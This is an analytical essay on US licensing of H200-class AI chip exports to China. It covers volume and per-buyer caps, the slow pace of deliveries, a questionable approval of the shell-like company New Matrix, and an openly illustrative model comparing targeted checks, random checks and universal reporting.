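Case-by-case licensing is the most flexible targeted tool because officials can assess each buyer separately and attach conditions. The January 2026 policy on H200-class chips applies this approach to the riskiest destination.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The revised policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it should refuse shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

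A chip made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China. There, an American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, and the government collects a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). This detour helps enforcement because it produces a US export declaration, which a direct shipment from Taiwan would not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set many other conditions, but they differ greatly in how easily American officials can check them:

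| Condition | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than the exporter states | The American testing laboratory |
| Exports stay within the volume cap | The chip company's sales records |
| Exports do not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | Order books and production plans, mostly at the chip company and its foundry |
| No military or blacklisted user gets the chips or remote access to them | The buyer's records in China |
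| A cloud provider does not pass trained model weights to undisclosed users | Computers in China |

The first three conditions mainly protect American supply and confirm what is being sold, and BIS can check them fairly well. The last two address the purpose of the controls, but to check those, BIS depends largely on the buyer. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, consider it structurally very difficult to verify how anyone uses the chips inside China.

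The condition on model weights looks particularly hard to enforce, because weights are files that someone can copy in an afternoon. Read literally, the condition might also stop a cloud customer from publishing an open model trained on these chips, since anyone could download it. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models, so BIS would do well to clarify whether the condition allows this.

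#### How the volume cap works

For each type of chip, the cap limits the total TPP exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application. When only one model is involved, this is the same as comparing numbers of chips.

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. The cap would allow half that number, or about 1 million, which is close to the "just under" 1 million that Tang and Tran report. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so this is about 1 million H100-equivalents, one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

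Because the cap counts past shipments, it doesn't shrink when American data centres retire their H200s. It also limits only the total, so a million chips count the same whether they go to online shops or to a few companies that work closely with the army.

Per-buyer limits address part of this problem. In March 2026 US officials were considering a cap of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips per Chinese company, with AMD's similar MI325 counting towards it, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each, as reported in The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives the allowance as up to 100,000.

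Even the lower figure is almost 100 times the computing power that BIS calls "significant" when a data centre abroad rents chips to Chinese companies. Both the purchase and the rental need a licence, but a government willing to approve the purchase will find it hard to explain why the rental is a grave danger.

#### Where the licensed chips went

Peters, the head of US export enforcement, told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By July more buyers had licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). The first significant deliveries came in August.

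The obstacle was Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also moved through intermediaries and indirect routes.

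US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips in that stockpile have already crossed the border that matters to BIS. The remaining barrier is a Chinese import rule, which BIS does not control. If an intermediary sells some of the chips to a company not named on a licence, the exporter's paperwork will still look correct.

Legal supply may eventually take business from smugglers, as supporters of licensed sales can argue, but it had not by the end of October. Sellers in mainland China were then asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million). As long as Beijing limits legal imports, an American licence does little to reduce a smuggler's profit.

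### The approved company with an empty office

On 7 November 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had approved a Chinese company, New Matrix, to assemble H200s into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reprints the article. New Matrix was 17 months old. Its listed address, in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the park's property managers had no record of it.

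The approval was for New Matrix to do assembly, though some later summaries call it a buyer. This makes the finding more worrying in one respect, because an assembler can handle chips for several customers and knows where each server goes.

An empty registered office is fairly weak evidence on its own, because companies often work elsewhere and a new one might not have moved in yet. The ownership records are more troubling. Two of the main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Wise Road is a private equity firm that the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. This is an opinion about ownership, and 彭 notes that there is no public evidence that New Matrix's chips went to anyone forbidden to have them.

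It was also the second such case. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra's address. It reported that other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. Such ties do not by themselves make a company a military user under the rules, but they are a good reason to look closely at it.

BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and pointed to its penalties and more than 90 new enforcement officers. It did not say whether anyone had visited New Matrix. Comparing BIS with a reporter is a little unfair, because an official visit in China needs the Chinese government's cooperation and a reporter can walk into a lobby without it. But BIS could still have refused or delayed the application until it got an answer.

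The number of applications does not easily excuse the approval either. BIS expected the new policy to bring only about 100 extra applications a year, and it had cleared roughly two dozen companies by November, so it could have investigated every one. A targeted system is supposed to lead to this kind of scrutiny, but here it seems not to have done so.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented to make the comparison clear. Of 10,000 chip deals a year, 100 are diversions, and an agency can examine 500 deals. The agency's warning signs flag 1,000 deals, including 60 of the diversions. Examining a diversion always exposes it.

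If the agency examines 500 flagged deals, it finds:

500 × (60 ÷ 1,000) = 30 diversions

If it examines 500 deals picked at random from all 10,000, it finds:

500 × (100 ÷ 10,000) = 5 diversions

Targeting is six times as effective as random checks. If half the flagged smugglers learn the warning signs and move to channels that the agency does not flag, only 30 diversions remain in the flagged group, and the agency finds 15. This is half as many as before but still three times as many as random checks would find. Five-sixths of the flagged smugglers would have to move before random checks did equally well.

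So random inspection is a poor reason for a blanket rule. A better reason is that the agency could use reports on every deal to see where smugglers have gone and update its flags.

To see how much that helps, suppose that every seller must report every deal, and that handling the reports takes as much staff time as 100 examinations, so the agency can now examine only 400 deals. Suppose also that two-thirds of the smugglers who moved chose the same new channel, such as young companies in a country that the old flags did not cover, and that this channel contains 400 deals.

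If half the flagged smugglers have moved, 20 of them are in the new channel. An agency that studies the reports can examine all 400 deals there and find all 20. If it doesn't read the reports, it will keep checking the old flagged group and find 12, fewer than if it had never asked for reports.

| Share of flagged smugglers who move | No universal reports | Reports used | Reports unread |
|---|---|---|---|
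| None | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| A quarter | 22.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Half | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 7.5 | 30 | 6 |

The figures are averages. When the share that moves is *m*, the agency finds 30 × (1 − *m*) diversions without reports. With reports, it finds 40 × *m* once the new channel is the better place to look. The two are equal when *m* is three-sevenths, or about 43%. The agency finds more diversions with reporting only if *m* is higher than that and somebody uses the reports. At lower shares, the loss of examinations outweighs the benefit of reporting.

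The bottom row overstates how well reporting works. Smugglers who notice the new flags can switch channels again, and they may not all choose the same one. If they spread evenly across the 9,000 unflagged deals, fewer than 1% of those deals would be diversions, and the reports might reveal no pattern.

Setting aside 50 of an agency's 500 examinations for random unflagged deals would take less effort, but it would be a slow way to notice the shift. After half the flagged smugglers have moved, the 9,000 unflagged deals contain 70 diversions, so 50 checks a year would find one about every two and a half years. By then the smugglers could have moved several times. Reports would show a sudden rise in orders from new companies in one country much sooner, without anyone visiting a data centre.

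The model also counts a deal for eight chips the same as one for 8,000. Epoch AI attributed nearly 90% of the computing power in its list of allegations to two cases, so an agency that focused on the largest deals might find most of the smuggled chips even if it missed most of the smugglers. This favours targeting large orders, at least until smugglers start splitting them.

### Is there evidence that wider coverage reduces diversion?

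Nobody has published a study that measures chip diversion before and after a wider licence requirement, or compares similar countries with and without one. The Framework cannot serve as a test because BIS withdrew it, and the five-country requirement is too new.

Licensing was extended to more countries in October 2023. Most of the large schemes that prosecutors have described since then ran through places where an apparently local buyer needed no licence, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Japan. This would fit with licensing deterring brokers, who then go elsewhere. But smugglers might have chosen South-East Asia anyway, because companies were building data centres and assembling servers there.

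Vietnam's experience, by contrast, suggests that a licence requirement does not stop all shipments through a country. The 2023 extension covered Vietnam, yet it was one of the transit countries for the shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments were small, and some may have come before the requirement. They also don't show how much more would have passed through Vietnam if no licence had been required.

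Prices are also hard to interpret. A threefold rise in the price of H200 servers could mean that prosecutions and closer checks had made smuggling harder, but it could equally reflect China's growing demand for computing power and Beijing's limits on legal imports. The rise came before the November rule, so it cannot be evidence for the five-country requirement.

The older supercomputer law is hardly more helpful. GAO counted the notices exporters filed and the visits officials made, but did not estimate how many computers would have been diverted without them. These counts measure the agency's work, which can increase every year without reducing diversion.

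There is somewhat better evidence that targeted checks can stop individual sales. Suppliers' own checks, for example, prevented the $170 million Thai order. But nobody has yet answered the displacement question of whether the people behind such orders give up or try a more careful approach with another supplier.

Both approaches are complicated by a problem Tang and Tran raise: Chinese companies can buy chips legally, smuggle them or rent them abroad, and tightening one channel can push demand into another. If H200s became plentiful in China, for example, companies might rent less from foreign clouds. The fall in rentals would then look like a success for the remote-access rule even if the rule had not caused it.

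### Reports from all, licences for some, inspections of a few

A mixed design would separate reporting, licensing and inspection, which a blanket licence combines. Every seller of advanced chips would report the buyer, its ultimate owner, the delivery address and the serial numbers, including for resales. Only riskier deals would need a licence before shipping. Inspectors would visit a small number of sites chosen from the reports.

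BIS already does part of this by letting sellers report sales to American companies in the five countries instead of applying for a licence. But a sale to an apparently local company in Japan or India generally requires neither a report nor a licence, and brokers have allegedly used both countries.

Reporting burdens companies less than waiting for permission. At BIS's usual figure of about half an hour per filing, 10,000 reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees. If BIS staff spent as long reading each report, the work would fill about three of the enforcement unit's 299 positions, or 1%. The invented model, which assumes that handling reports would cut the agency's examinations by a fifth, may therefore overstate the burden of reporting. Much depends on whether BIS modernises its databases.

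The low cost of reporting also helps regulators deal with divided orders. Members of a working group run by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a customer can split its work among about ten clusters, a monitoring threshold may have to be ten times lower to detect it. A tenfold cut to BIS's limit for remote access would bring it down to about 76 H100s, or fewer than ten servers. A short report would be much easier to justify at that level than a licence requirement, which would affect a great many universities and start-ups.

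However, even reporting intrudes on privacy when chips are rented. Tang and Tran point out that linking small accounts across cloud providers means examining the payments, identities and usage patterns of customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Reports of hardware sales can avoid most of this intrusion because they cover who owns a server, not what it is used for.

BIS would then require licences where the benefits justify a delay: very large orders, new companies with unclear owners, routes that smugglers have recently used, and significant rentals to Chinese companies. Tang and Tran's group also discussed a "tiered cloud", with stricter rules for Blackwell-class systems than for older chips. Its members thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because BIS can attach conditions on users and locations to the export. They saw harder legal questions for data centres inside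 the United States.

Tang and Tran's group saw value in location signals, such as ping checks, for choosing which sites to inspect, but not as proof against diversion.

The known cases give a rough idea of what the mixed design would catch. When 17,544 GB300s went to Megaspeed in Malaysia in November 2025, a truthful report would have given the company's name and the size of the order to an agency that was already investigating the company. The alleged order through a Japanese front company would have been harder to catch, since the first report would have named only the front company. BIS would have needed to notice that a company with no obvious use for more than 1,000 servers was buying them, or that they were going to an address in another country.

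Smugglers would file false reports, but these would still be somewhat useful because investigators could check them against the manufacturer's serial numbers, the shipping records and the buyer's later answers. Prosecutors could also bring charges over the false statements, as the Singapore cases show. But universal reporting would require Taiwanese and other foreign companies to tell the US government about sales made entirely outside the United States, and their governments may well object. Sharing the relevant records with those governments might make the requirement easier to accept.

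The mixed design would not have prevented New Matrix's approval. BIS already required a licence for every sale, and it approved an application with the company's name on it. Publishing the names of approved companies would be one inexpensive remedy. The full list for the H200 is not public, and companies would probably complain that publication would reveal their plans. But journalists found two doubtful addresses among about two dozen approvals, and with a published list they could have started looking before the chips were due to ship.
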